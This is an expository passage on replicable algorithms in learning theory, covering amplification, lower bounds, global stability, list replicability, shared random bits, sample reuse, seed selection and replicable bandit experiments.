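Banihashem and colleagues show how to reduce the probability of a wrong answer with little extra data when answers can be checked. Their algorithm first computes a replicable candidate that may be wrong with probability about ρ. It then checks the candidate on fresh data and replaces it with an ordinary, non-replicable answer if it fails the check. Two runs usually get the same correct candidate, and then both keep it. The final answer is wrong only if the check or the ordinary algorithm fails, and making these more reliable does not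 multiply the data needed by 1/ρ².

The check needs some slack, because a candidate whose error is exactly τ would pass only about half the time. When estimating an average, the algorithm therefore aims for a candidate within τ/2 of the true value. It then makes a fresh estimate, accurate to within τ/8, and accepts the candidate if the two numbers are within 3τ/4 of each other. This accepts every candidate within τ/2 of the true value and rejects every candidate more than τ away. The check saves many samples when ρ is small. With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, each tenfold reduction in β requires about 4.7 million extra samples with rounding alone, but only about 30,000 with the check.

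### Why the price is unavoidable

Rounding, the heavy-hitters algorithm and amplification all multiply the number of samples needed by about 1/ρ². Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable, using the problem of deciding from repeated flips whether a coin lands heads with probability 1/2−τ or 1/2+τ. Order log(1/β)/τ² flips are enough without replicability, but a replicable algorithm needs at least order 1/(τ²ρ²). The same bound applies to statistical queries, because an algorithm that replicably estimates the share of heads to within less than τ can solve the coin problem by checking whether the estimate is at least 1/2.

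The difficulty comes from coins whose bias lies between the two promised values. Either answer is acceptable on these coins, but the definition still requires two runs to agree on every one of them. At the two promised biases, any accurate algorithm is already replicable, since two runs disagree only if one of them is wrong.

The proof assumes that β is at most 1/16, ρ is below 1/16 and τ is below 1/4. It first looks for a single bad seed. Suppose the true bias p is itself random, uniform between 1/2−τ and 1/2+τ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds four times its average less than a quarter of the time. Applying this to the two error probabilities and to the probability of disagreement shows that some seed meets three conditions at once:

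- At bias 1/2−τ, the algorithm answers "high" with probability at most 1/4.
- At bias 1/2+τ, it answers "high" with probability at least 3/4.
- On average over p, two runs disagree with probability at most 4ρ.

Now fix this seed, and let f(p) be the probability of the answer "high" when the coin has bias p. If a_j is the share of flip sequences with j heads that lead to "high", then

f(p) = Σ_j a_j · C(n, j) · p^j · (1−p)^(n−j),

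where C(n, j) is the number of sequences of n flips with j heads. This is a polynomial in p, so it varies continuously. It rises from at most 1/4 to at least 3/4, so it equals 1/2 at some bias q in between. On a coin with bias q, two runs disagree half the time.

A single bad coin would do little harm, since a random p would almost never hit it. The next step is to show that coins close to q are bad too, because f cannot be very steep. Its derivative is

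f′(p) = Σ_j a_j · C(n, j) · p^j · (1−p)^(n−j) · (j − np)/(p(1−p)).

Each a_j is at most 1, and p(1−p) is at least 3/16 in this range, so the slope is at most 16/3 times the average distance between the number of heads and its expected value np. This average is at most the standard deviation, which is at most √n/2, so the slope of f is less than 3√n.

To get from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, f has to change by 1/6, which requires p to move by at least 1/(18√n). There is therefore an interval of length at least 1/(9√n) around q on which f stays between 1/3 and 2/3. For any coin in it, two runs disagree with probability 2f(1−f), which is at least 4/9. A random p from a range of width 2τ lands in this interval with probability at least 1/(18τ√n), so the average probability of disagreement is at least 2/(81τ√n). But it is at most 4ρ, which gives

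n ≥ 1/(162τρ)².

The constant is far too small for planning a study, since with τ = ρ = 0.05 the inequality only requires seven flips. The proof establishes the rate of growth, and rounding matches that rate up to logarithmic factors. The bound also limits amplification. On the order of 1/τ² flips are enough to solve the coin problem with a constant ρ, so a general method that reached smaller values of ρ with much less than a 1/ρ² increase in data would contradict the bound. Banihashem and colleagues accordingly describe the increase in data that amplification requires as essentially tight.

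*Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2024) gives a second proof, based on information theory. If two coins differ in bias by much less than 1/√n, then n flips give too little information to distinguish them, so f must be nearly the same for both. The proof also covers rare events. To distinguish a bias of p₀ from a larger bias of q₀, both below 1/2, a replicable algorithm needs on the order of q₀/((q₀−p₀)²ρ²) flips, up to logarithmic factors. For p₀ = 0.001 and q₀ = 0.002, the factor q₀ makes this 500 times smaller than the earlier upper bound of order 1/((q₀−p₀)²ρ²).

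### Stopping early

The lower bound applies to the worst-case number of flips, and Hopkins and colleagues found that the average number can be much lower. Their algorithm for the coin problem uses the seed to draw a cut-off between the two biases, as in the cut-off survey. It then estimates the bias in rounds, halving the permitted error each time, and stops as soon as the estimate is clearly on one side of the cut-off, so the number of flips is not fixed in advance.

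With τ = 0.05 and a true bias of 0.5, the cut-off falls between 0.45 and 0.55. If the cut-off is 0.53, it takes on the order of 1/0.03², or about 1,100, flips to tell that the coin's bias is below it. If the cut-off is 0.501, it takes on the order of a million. Most seeds put the cut-off far from the true bias, and in those cases the standard algorithm collects far more data than it needs.

Two runs may stop in different rounds and still agree. Each stops only when its estimate differs from the cut-off by more than twice the permitted error, so the true bias is almost certainly on the same side of the cut-off as the estimate. The runs are likely to disagree only if the cut-off is within about ρτ of the true bias, which happens with probability of order ρ.

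The distance x between the cut-off and a true bias of 1/2 is uniform between 0 and τ, and the cost at distance x is of order 1/x². Averaging over distances from ρτ to τ gives

(1/τ) ∫ dx/x² = (1/τ²)(1/ρ − 1).

The expected number of flips is therefore of order 1/(τ²ρ), and the full 1/(τ²ρ²) is necessary only for a fraction of seeds of order ρ. No algorithm can do much better on average. If an algorithm needed m flips on average, we could stop it after m/ρ flips and finish with an ordinary test. By Markov's inequality, we would stop it early with probability at most ρ, so the result would still be replicable, with ρ larger by a constant factor. The worst-case lower bound would then apply to m/ρ, so m must be at least of order 1/(τ²ρ).

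Hopkins and colleagues designed an early-stopping version of the heavy-hitters algorithm. With it, the amplification procedure can make any replicable algorithm more replicable using on the order of 1/ρ samples in expectation, instead of 1/ρ².

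## What happens when the two runs do not share a seed?

Two teams may be unable to share a seed because they work in different places or because the first team didn't record its random bits. Each run then draws its own seed, and two runs are likely to agree only if most samples and seeds lead to the same output. For most problems, no algorithm can guarantee this on every data distribution, however much data the teams collect.

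### Two measures of agreement

*Global stability* is the standard measure of agreement between runs with separate seeds. Bun, Livni and Moran introduced it in 2020 as a step towards private learning. For a given data distribution, let P(h) be the probability, over the sample and the algorithm's random bits, that a run returns h. Global stability is either the probability of the most likely output, max P(h), or the probability that two independent runs return the same output, Σ P(h)². Under either definition, an algorithm is g-globally stable if this number is at least g on every distribution.

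The two forms differ by at most a square:

max P(h) ≥ Σ P(h)² ≥ (max P(h))².

The first inequality holds because replacing one factor P(h) in each term by the maximum cannot decrease the sum, and the remaining factors add up to 1. The second holds because the sum includes the square of the largest probability. If the most likely output has probability 0.1, two runs therefore agree between 1 and 10 per cent of the time. They agree 10 per cent of the time if there are ten equally likely outputs, and about 1 per cent of the time if each of the other outputs has negligible probability.

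Hopkins and Moran close this gap with more data, by running the algorithm many times on fresh samples and returning the most common output. In the second example, the new algorithm returns the popular output almost every time. In general, if the most likely output has probability g, at most about 1/g outputs can be as likely, and the new algorithm nearly always returns one of them. Two runs then agree with probability close to g or higher. The best achievable value for a task, which we can call its global stability, is therefore the same in both forms. Random bits do not improve it, because the algorithm can try all its seeds on the given sample and return the most frequent result.

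### Why agreement stops at one half

Suppose an algorithm estimates the share p of a population that holds some opinion, to within 0.1, and fails with probability β below 1/2. Let z be its most likely output when p = 0.2. If z has probability at most 1/2, two runs with independent seeds give the same output at most half the time on this population.

If z has probability above 1/2 at p = 0.2, it must be an acceptable answer there, so z is at most 0.3. As in the coin problem, the probability of z changes continuously as p rises from 0.2 to 0.8. At p = 0.8, z is a wrong answer, so its probability is at most β. So for some population q in between, z has probability exactly 1/2. All other outputs share the remaining 1/2, so two runs on this population agree with probability at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

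As with rounding to the nearest tenth, where populations such as 0.55 play the role of q, a larger sample does not help.

In *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning*, Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023) make the same argument in small steps. They suppose that, for each coin, an algorithm returns one canonical estimate with probability at least 2/3. If two coins differ in bias by 1/(10n), the results of n tosses have total variation distance at most 0.1. The algorithm therefore returns the first coin's canonical estimate on the second coin with probability at least 0.56. No other estimate can then have probability 2/3 on the second coin, so the two coins must have the same canonical estimate. When n is 40,000, a chain of 240,000 such steps leads from a bias of 0.2 to a bias of 0.8, so the coins at both ends would share an estimate that cannot be right for both.

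If two runs of the algorithm must agree on every distribution, the limit applies to any task that includes two distributions, D₀ and D₁, with no acceptable answer in common. The path between them consists of mixtures, where each record comes from D₁ with probability t and from D₀ otherwise, and t goes from 0 to 1.

If a learner only has to give the same output in both runs when the data are realizable, there may be no such path. Suppose there is only one possible example, which always has the label 0 or always has the label 1. A learner that outputs the label in its sample is always right and gives the same output in both runs. Mixtures that would connect the two cases contain both labels, so they are not realizable.

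When the two runs share a seed, q depends on that seed, as in the cut-off survey, so each population is bad for only a small fraction of seeds.

### Why 1 per cent cannot always become 99 per cent

With a shared seed, amplification can make a weakly replicable algorithm strongly replicable. Chase and colleagues found that this is not possible in general without a shared seed, because the global stability of a finite class of classifiers can be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, the class of all 2^d labellings of d points has global stability exactly 1/d.

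For d = 2, the upper limit comes from another path. Call the points x₀ and x₁, and let t go from −1 to 1. The point x₁ appears with probability |t|, with label 0 if t is negative and label 1 if t is positive. Otherwise the learner sees x₀ with label 1. At t = 0, x₁ disappears from the data, so its label can switch without a jump in the data distribution, and some rule in the class fits the data all along the path. An accurate learner must label x₁ with 0 at t = −1 and with 1 at t = 1, so somewhere in between the two labels are equally likely, and no rule can have probability above 1/2 at that point.

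For d points, the construction has one parameter t_j for each of x₁, …, x_{d−1}. The point x_j appears with probability |t_j|/(d−1), and the sign of t_j determines its label. The point x₀ has the remaining probability. Chase and colleagues sort the possible outputs into d groups. Group 0 contains the rules that label all of x₁, …, x_{d−1} with 1, and group j contains the rules whose first 0 label is on x_j.

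If t_j = −1, the rules in group 0 are wrong about x_j, which appears with probability 1/(d−1), so a sufficiently accurate learner almost never returns one. If t_j = 1, it almost never returns a rule from group j. The probability of group 0 minus that of group j therefore goes from negative to positive as t_j increases, apart from a small error that the proof controls. The Poincaré–Miranda theorem, which extends the intermediate value theorem to several functions of several variables, gives parameters at which all d−1 differences are zero at once. Each of the d groups then has probability 1/d, so no single rule has probability greater than 1/d.

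A class of VC dimension d contains every labelling of some d points, so its global stability is at most 1/d. If d is 100, then for every sufficiently accurate learner there is a distribution on which two runs without a shared seed agree at most about 1 per cent of the time. With a shared seed, two runs can agree 99 per cent of the time if the class is finite. The algorithms that achieve this must be randomised, because sharing a seed makes no difference to a deterministic algorithm.

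### A short list instead of one answer

An algorithm that can't always return the same output may still nearly always return one of a few outputs. Chase et al. and Dixon et al. introduced this property to learning theory in 2023 as *list replicability*. A learner has list size L if, for every distribution in the realizable setting, there is a list of L rules, each with error at most α, that contains the learner's output with probability at least 1−β. The list may depend on the distribution, but L must be the same for every distribution and must not change as β shrinks and the sample grows. The *list replicability number* of a class is the smallest L that works for every α.

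Chase and colleagues proved that the global stability of a class is exactly 1/L, where L is its list replicability number. One direction is easy, because if L outputs have a total probability of nearly 1, at least one of them has a probability of nearly 1/L or more.

For the other direction, suppose a learner's most likely output always has probability at least 0.3. A new learner runs it on many separate batches of data and keeps the rules that it returns on at least 27.5 per cent of them. With enough batches, every rule kept has a true probability above 25 per cent, so there are at most three. The new learner then tests these rules on fresh data and returns one with a small error. It has list size 3, so its most likely output has probability of nearly 1/3. Global stability can therefore rise from 0.3 to 1/3. Going further would require a list of two, so no class can have a global stability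 strictly between 1/3 and 1/2.

A simple learner achieves a list size of d for labelling d points:

1. Draw a cut-off uniformly between 0 and α/(2d).
2. Give each point whose share of the sample reaches the cut-off the label it has in the sample.
3. Label every other point 1.

The ignored points make up less than α/2 of the sample, so the error is small. Suppose three points have probabilities 0.98, 0.012 and 0.008, their true label is 0, and α = 0.1. The cut-off lies between 0 and 0.0167. Depending on its value, the learner labels all three points correctly, only the first two, or only the first. Of the eight possible labellings, only these three are likely. In general, the learner keeps the j most common points for some j from 1 to d, which gives at most d outputs. If two points are almost equally common, their order in the sample can change, but the random cut-off rarely falls between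 their shares.

The list can also be much shorter than one would expect from other measures of difficulty. For thresholds on a finite set of points, Chase and colleagues found a learner with list size 2, however many points there are. It tries the cut-offs from one end and stops at the first whose sample error is below a tolerance, which rises slightly at each step. If a cut-off only just passes or fails, the next one clearly passes, so the output is one of two neighbours. With t cut-offs, some neighbouring tolerances differ by only about α/(2t²), so the sample has to grow with t, and the method does not extend to thresholds on the whole real line.

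Lists also work for numerical answers. To estimate the bias of a single coin, an algorithm can round a good estimate to a fixed grid, which leaves two likely outputs. For d coins, rounding each estimate separately can leave 2^d outputs, because that many cells meet at a corner of a d-dimensional grid. Dixon and colleagues instead stagger the cells like bricks in a wall, where three bricks meet at a point rather than four. In d dimensions, no small region touches more than d+1 staggered cells, so ten coins need a list of 11 outputs instead of 1,024. The estimates then have to be about d times as accurate, which takes about d² times as much data per coin. A version of Sperner's lemma, a result about colouring the corners of subdivided triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, implies that no algorithm can reduce the list to d outputs.

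### How long the lists have to be

Chase and colleagues' lower bound on the list size for labelling d points holds only when the permitted error is below about 1/d. For larger errors, the best earlier lower bound was about half as large. Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* by proving that the list must contain at least d rules whenever the permitted error is below 1/2. A learner therefore cannot use fewer than d rules by allowing more error within this range.

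Their proof treats the data distributions as points on a sphere. Give each of the d points a weight equal to its probability, with a plus sign if its label is 1 and a minus sign if its label is 0. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1, so for d = 2 the possible distributions form a diamond, and for d = 3 they form the surface of an octahedron. Stretching turns these shapes into a circle and a sphere. If h_i is +1 or −1 according to how a rule labels point i, and w_i is the weight of that point, then

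Σ h_i · w_i = 1 − 2 · error.

The distributions on which a rule has error below 1/2 are therefore exactly those on one side of a plane through the centre.

For a learner with list size L, each rule has a region, the set of distributions on which the learner returns that rule with probability above 1/(L+1). These regions cover the sphere, because at least one rule on each list has probability of nearly 1/L. Each region lies within an open hemisphere, because a rule with that much probability must be on the list and so has error below 1/2. The theorem of Blondal and colleagues states that if finitely many open sets of this kind cover a sphere in d-dimensional space, then d of them share a point. At that point, d rules each have probability above 1/(L+1), which is possible only if L is at least d.

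The same theorem gives the list size for *large-margin half-spaces*. The examples are points on a unit sphere in d dimensions, and each point's label depends on which side of a plane through the centre it lies. No point is closer to the plane than a given margin. If the margin is 0.5, the VC dimension is at most 4 for every d, so the amount of data an ordinary learner needs does not grow with d. But Blondal and colleagues proved that the list replicability number is exactly d for every margin below 1/√2, which means 1,000 rules in 1,000 dimensions. For margins close enough to 1, it falls to d/2 + 1, rounded up, or 501 rules in 1,000 dimensions.

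A second paper, Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026), *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability*, relates list size to *sign-rank*, the smallest number of dimensions in which points can represent the examples and half-spaces through the origin can represent the rules. The same team had already proved that a finite class's list replicability number is never more than its sign-rank, and here they show that it can be far smaller. Their example comes from finite projective planes, which consist of N points and N lines, with any two points lying on exactly one common line. Each rule labels the points of one line 1 and all others 0.

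A learner for this class needs at most three outputs. If the sample contains two different points with label 1, the learner returns the line through them. If it contains only one such point and that point is common, the learner returns the rule that labels only this point 1. Otherwise it labels everything 0. The sign-rank, however, is at least N^(1/4) for a plane with N points, which is 100 when N is 100 million. The paper also shows that a learner solving two unrelated problems needs a list no longer than the two separate lists combined, because it can coordinate its choices from them. Two problems with lists of 10 need at most 20 joint outputs, not 100.

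In November 2026, Guangjian Zhang's *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices* proved that m rules on n points never need a list longer than 805 · ln(2m) · ln(2n). Blondal and colleagues had conjectured this bound up to the constant. Chase and colleagues had asked whether a constant times log m is always enough, and an earlier construction had shown that it is not. For a million rules on a million points, Zhang's bound is about 169,000, compared with 500,001 from the older general bound. Zhang also constructed classes with N rules on N points that need lists of length at least (log₂ N)²/72. Together with the upper bound, this shows that the longest list such classes can need grows in proportion to log² N.

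### How a few shared bits restore agreement

The length of the list determines how long the shared seed must be. Dixon and colleagues introduced *certificate complexity*, the number of random bits that two runs must share so that most settings of those bits have a canonical output. The runs can keep their other random bits private. With ℓ shared bits there are at most 2^ℓ canonical outputs, so the algorithm has a list of at most that size.

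For d coins, Dixon and colleagues use ℓ shared bits to choose one of 2^ℓ positions for a rounding grid. For each coin, at most one position puts a grid boundary too close to the coin's true bias, so with ten coins and ten bits, at most 10 of the 1,024 positions are bad. Three bits are too few for ten coins, because they allow only eight canonical outputs and the list must have at least 11 entries.

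Hopkins and Moran showed that the same relationship holds for every statistical task. If a task has global stability g, the minimum number of shared bits two runs need to agree more than half the time is between log₂(1/g) and log₂(1/g) + 1. To make an algorithm ρ-replicable, log₂(1/g) + log₂(1/ρ) bits, rounded up, are enough. For labelling 100 points, g = 1/100 and log₂(1/g) is 6.64, so the minimum for agreeing more than half the time is seven bits. Fourteen bits are enough for ρ = 0.01. For a million rules on a million points, Zhang's bound implies that 18 bits are always enough for two runs to agree more than half the time.

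The lower bound follows from guessing the seed. If two runs that share ℓ bits agree more than half the time, then for each distribution some string makes the algorithm return one particular output, the canonical one, with probability above 1/2. Without shared bits, we can pick a string at random, run the algorithm many times with it, and return the most common result. The string is the right one with probability 2^(−ℓ), and in that case we almost always return the canonical output. That output therefore has probability nearly 2^(−ℓ), so g is at least 2^(−ℓ).

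The upper bound comes from an algorithm with random thresholds, similar to the heavy-hitters method. It starts from an algorithm A whose most likely output has probability at least g:

1. Run A many times on fresh samples, and estimate the probability of each output.
2. Use the shared bits to choose one of T thresholds, g−s, g−2s, …, g−Ts, where the spacing s is very small.
3. List the outputs whose estimated probability is at least the threshold, and return the first one in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order.

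If every estimate is accurate to within s/3, two runs can produce different lists only if some output has a true probability within s/3 of the chosen threshold. Each output can be this close to at most one threshold. All the thresholds are only just below g, so at most 1/g outputs are likely enough to be this close to any of them. The most likely output has probability at least g, which is more than s/3 above every threshold. So at most 1/g − 1 thresholds have an output this close, and a random threshold is one of them with probability at most (1/g − 1)/T.

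For g = 1/4, at most three thresholds are bad. With three shared bits, the algorithm can choose among eight thresholds, so two runs agree with probability close to 5/8 or higher. For ρ = 0.01, the algorithm needs at least 300 thresholds, and choosing among them takes nine shared bits.

The method saves random bits but uses a lot of data. With g = 1/4 and eight thresholds, the spacing must be about 0.006 so that at most four outputs matter. The estimates must then be accurate to within 0.002, which takes on the order of 250,000 runs of A. Methods that use less data often rely on correlated sampling and can need much longer seeds.

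A replicable algorithm with a long seed may have a very long list, because each seed can have a different canonical output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point this out in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* for programs that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. They designed an algorithm for this setting whose list grows only polynomially with the number of situations, actions and steps.

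### Random bits for privacy

Differentially private algorithms also need random bits, and good ones are hard to generate in large quantities. Hopkins and Moran cite an estimate that the privacy system of the 2020 US census used 90 terabytes of random bits. They also relate the global stability of a task to the number of random bits a private algorithm needs for it, although this result is less exact than the one for replicability.

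In one direction, a task with global stability g has an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that uses about

log₂(1/g) + log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1/δ)

random bits, plus a constant and a term of order log log(1/δ). For g = 1/100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the three main terms add up to about 30 bits. The private algorithm needs more data than the stable one, by a factor of order log(1/β) · log(1/δ)/(g³ε). It chooses from a short list of candidate outputs, and a few bits are enough to imitate a random choice from a short list closely.

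In the other direction, a private algorithm that uses k random bits implies a global stability of at least a constant times 2^(−k). Such an algorithm has at most 2^k possible outputs on any one sample. If its privacy guarantee is strong enough, its output distribution on a typical sample is close to the average distribution over all samples. The outputs possible on one typical sample therefore have a total probability of at least 0.3 over all samples, so at least one of them has probability 0.3 · 2^(−k) or more. Running the algorithm repeatedly and returning the most common output then gives a stable algorithm.

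This argument requires ε to be at most of order 1/√(n log n) and δ at most of order 1/n, so it does not cover private algorithms with a constant ε such as 0.1. The usual way to strengthen a weak privacy guarantee is to run the algorithm on a random part of a larger dataset, but choosing that part takes on the order of n · log(1/ε) extra random bits. Hopkins and Moran leave open whether on the order of log(n/ε) extra bits would be enough.

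## What can someone who reruns the analysis conclude from agreement or disagreement?

Suppose a team publishes an algorithm proven to be replicable with ρ = 0.01, along with its seed and output, and a second team reruns it with that seed on its own sample. If the code is correct, the seed was random and both samples came independently from the same source, the outputs differ with probability at most 1 per cent. A mismatch is therefore evidence against one of these assumptions, much like a significant result at the 1 per cent level, though it does not show which one failed. Ordinary estimates nearly always differ between samples, so a mismatch between them is not evidence of a problem.

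A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because it doesn't show that the populations are alike or that the answer is right. An algorithm that always returns 0.5 produces a match on any data. In the cut-off survey, two populations with true shares of 0.5 and 0.55 lead to different answers only if the cut-off falls between them, which has probability 0.25.

### What the output reveals about the sample

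The output of a replicable algorithm depends little on the particular sample, because another sample would almost always have led to the same output. Impagliazzo and colleagues use this to show that a replicable learner rarely overfits. With probability at least 1−ρ−β, the rule it returns satisfies

true error ≤ sample error + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

The proof uses a hypothetical second run with the same seed and an independent sample. The rule h₂ from that run depends only on the second sample and the seed, so the first sample is fresh data for testing h₂. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error of h₂ on the first sample is more than t below its true error with probability at most e^(−2nt²), which equals β when t = √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). The two runs return the same rule with probability at least 1−ρ, so the bound also holds for the first run's rule, except with probability at most ρ+β.

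For β = 0.05, about 600 examples keep the gap below 0.05, whatever the class of rules. The classical bound needs about 51,000 examples for VC dimension 1, because it has to cover every rule in the class at once. However, the learner may need far more than 600 examples to be replicable.

The ρ in the failure probability is also unavoidable. An algorithm that memorises its sample on a tenth of seeds and returns a constant rule on the rest is 0.1-replicable. On that tenth of seeds, it makes no errors on its sample but may do no better than guessing on new data, however large n is.

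### Reusing one sample for many questions

Ordinary guarantees can fail when an analyst chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. Suppose a survey asks 40,000 people, half of whom vote, 1,000 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with voting. For each question, the analyst checks whether "yes" or "no" is slightly more common among voters in the sample. The analyst then predicts that a person votes if most of their answers match the ones more common among voters. These predictions are about 55 per cent accurate on the sample, although their true accuracy is 50 per cent and the ordinary sampling error is only a quarter of a percentage point.

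Answers from a replicable procedure contain little of the sample's noise. Suppose an analyst asks m questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, and a ρ-replicable procedure answers each one from n records. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that using one sample throughout, instead of a fresh sample for every question, changes the distribution of the full list of questions and answers by at most (m−1)ρ in total variation distance.

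The proof replaces one sample at a time. Let process i draw a fresh sample for each of the first i questions and keep using the i-th sample for the rest. Process 1 uses a single sample throughout, and process m always uses fresh ones. To compare process i with process i+1:

1. Give both processes the same seed, and the same samples for questions 1 to i−1. They get the same answers, so they ask the same question i.
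2. Let process i answer question i from a new sample T, and let process i+1 answer it from a separate new sample S. The question does not depend on either sample, so the answers match with probability at least 1−ρ.
3. Let both processes use T for all later questions. If their answers to question i match, they give identical answers from then on.

Each replacement therefore changes the distribution by at most ρ, and m−1 replacements turn process 1 into process m. With 20 questions and ρ = 0.001, the total change is at most 0.019. An analysis that reaches a false conclusion 5 per cent of the time with fresh samples does so at most 6.9 per cent of the time with a reused sample.

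Reusing one sample for several questions saves data only if the answers have to be replicable anyway. With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.005 per question, the rounding formulas require about 105 million records to answer 20 questions from one sample, and 2.1 billion to answer them from 20 separate samples. Ordinary estimates of the same accuracy need only about 33,000 records in total, even with 20 separate samples. Methods that solve many problems at once can reduce the number of records needed for replicable answers.

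### Testing the guarantee

Anyone with enough data can test an algorithm's replicability on a given population by drawing a random seed, running the algorithm with that seed on two fresh samples, and repeating this many times. If two runs disagree at least 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 299 pairs all agree is below 5 per cent.

This test covers only one population, so showing that an algorithm is replicable on every distribution requires a proof. For example, rounding an estimate to the nearest tenth would pass the test if the true share were 0.5 but not if it were 0.55.

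Differential privacy is harder to test because it applies to every pair of neighbouring datasets. The earlier algorithm that returns 1 only for one sequence of 40,000 answers violates it for every δ below 1. To detect the violation, a tester who can only run the algorithm would have to guess that sequence from 2^40,000 possibilities. Gilbert and McMillan prove in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (2018) that if a tester can efficiently verify a privacy guarantee, there are two databases that an attacker can efficiently tell apart. At the usual privacy parameters, verification takes an infeasible number of runs, even if the tester has an untrusted description of the algorithm.

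When δ = 0, an algorithm violates differential privacy if some output has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ on one dataset and 0 on its neighbour. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) cites a proof that no finite number of runs is enough to verify privacy in this case. The general problem is also hard for someone who can read the code. *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser, 2019) shows that deciding whether a program without loops is (ε, 0)-differentially private is complete for the complexity class coNP^PP, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

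Impagliazzo and colleagues present efficient testing as an advantage of replicability over differential privacy. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the replicability test covers one distribution, while a privacy test must cover every dataset.

### Choosing the seed

The guarantee averages over random seeds, so it does not apply to a seed that someone chose after seeing results. In the cut-off survey with a true share of one half, about half of all seeds lead to "yes". A team that wants a "yes" can try seeds until it gets one, and nearly everyone who reruns the analysis with that seed will get the same answer.

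Both answers are acceptable in that case, but choosing among seeds can also produce a wrong answer. If 1 per cent of seeds have an unacceptable canonical output, a team that tries 100 seeds has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the team published that seed, reruns that used it would reproduce the wrong answer. To prevent this, the team could commit to its algorithm and then take the seed from a public source that it does not control, such as a later lottery draw.

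An honest team can also draw a bad seed, such as one that sets the cut-off equal to the true share, so ten mismatches with the same seed may all come from that one draw.

Running the algorithm with new seeds helps check for both problems. Answers from different seeds needn't be identical, but two accurate estimates should be within 2τ of each other. For example, the earlier grids with offsets 0.031 and 0.037 can give 0.5403 and 0.4537 for a true share of one half, both within the tolerance of 0.05. If the first team has released its data, the second team can also run both samples with many new seeds. Frequent mismatches would suggest that the problem is in the data rather than the published seed. In their 2021 workshop paper, Impagliazzo and colleagues suggested using replicable methods to "audit" published results in situations like this.

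Seeds have a large effect in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed in 2018 and got learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues later found that, on a set of Atari games, comparisons with five runs per game show an improvement more than half the time when there is none. The seed in such experiments usually controls the simulated environment as well as the algorithm, so it mixes the environment's randomness with the algorithm's, which the definition of replicability keeps separate.

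### When the second sample comes from a different source

Suppose the first team samples from D₁ and the second from D₂, at total variation distance γ. We can draw a pair of records, one from each source, so that the two are identical with probability 1−γ. Drawing n such pairs gives the second team's sample and a shadow sample from D₁. The two samples differ somewhere with probability at most nγ. A run on the shadow sample disagrees with the first team's run with probability at most ρ, because both samples come from D₁. The two teams therefore disagree with probability at most

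ρ + nγ.

The earlier bound from Bun and colleagues replaced both samples, so it involved 2n records. This version replaces only one sample and requires the algorithm to be replicable only on D₁.

With 40,000 people per team, the bound becomes useless at γ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, where nγ reaches 1. More data can make an algorithm more replicable on a single source, but it weakens this guarantee because larger samples are more likely to contain a record that differs.

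As with the cut-off survey, rounding to a random grid does much better than the general bound. If the two sources are a distance γ apart, their true averages differ by at most γ, which adds at most γ/w to the chance that a cut separates the two sample averages. With w = 0.0926 and γ = 0.001, the increase is at most about 1.1 percentage points, whatever the sample size.

The definition also assumes that the records are independent. Suppose each team polls 10,000 households of four people who always agree, instead of 40,000 unrelated people. The standard deviation of the sample average then doubles, and so does the chance of disagreement in the cut-off survey, from about 1.4 to 2.8 per cent.

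### Causes of failed replications

Bun and colleagues name several causes of the replication crisis, including misapplied statistics, selective reporting, hypotheses that researchers write after seeing the results, and adaptive data analysis. The result on reusing samples directly addresses adaptive data analysis. Replicability also leaves less room for undocumented choices, because a second team needs the complete algorithm and the seed to rerun the analysis.

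Selective reporting weakens the guarantee. If a team tries k analyses, each ρ-replicable, and reports only one, the reported result can fail to match a rerun with probability up to kρ. With 20 analyses and ρ = 0.01, that is up to 20 per cent, but a reader who sees only one analysis would expect at most 1 per cent. The team can avoid this by including the selection step in the algorithm whose replicability it reports.

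Writing the hypothesis after looking at the raw data causes a similar problem, because the first sample then influences which algorithm the team runs. The definition does not address misapplied statistics. A replicable analysis of a badly worded questionnaire gives the same misleading answer each time.

### Experiments

Recent experiments have tested replicable algorithms on *bandit* problems, in which a program repeatedly picks one of K options and receives a noisy reward. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always picking the best option. Each choice depends on earlier rewards, so a single different reward can lead two runs to make different choices from then on. Two runs of a replicable bandit algorithm with the same random seed must match in every round with probability at least 1−ρ.

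If the algorithm updated its estimates after each of T rounds, about KT estimates would have to match between runs, which would take far too much data. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti et al., 2026) avoids this with an algorithm that updates its rounded estimate and chooses again only after doubling the number of times it has tried the current option. With five options and 250 million rounds, it updates at most 140 times. Its regret bound is of order K√(KT)/ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is K/ρ times the usual rate, or 25 times for K = 5 options and ρ = 0.2.

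*Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests algorithms that learn from comparisons between two options instead of numerical rewards. The simulations covered 30 problems with five options each and 200 pairs of runs per problem, with a target of ρ = 0.2. Both replicable algorithms made identical choices throughout in more than 80 per cent of pairs, while a standard algorithm did so in none.

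They also tested one of their algorithms on preferences from a language model, Qwen3.8-27B. The model summarised 30 Wikipedia articles for three audiences at two lengths, which gave six options, and a separate instance of the model judged pairs of summaries. The target was ρ = 0.25, and each run lasted 30,000 rounds. In 200 pairs of runs, Deb and colleagues measured these rates of complete agreement:

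| Algorithm | Share of pairs with identical choices |
|---|---|
| Updates in batches, with random rounding | 0.795 |
| Updates in batches, without rounding | 0.290 |
| Updates after every comparison | 0 |

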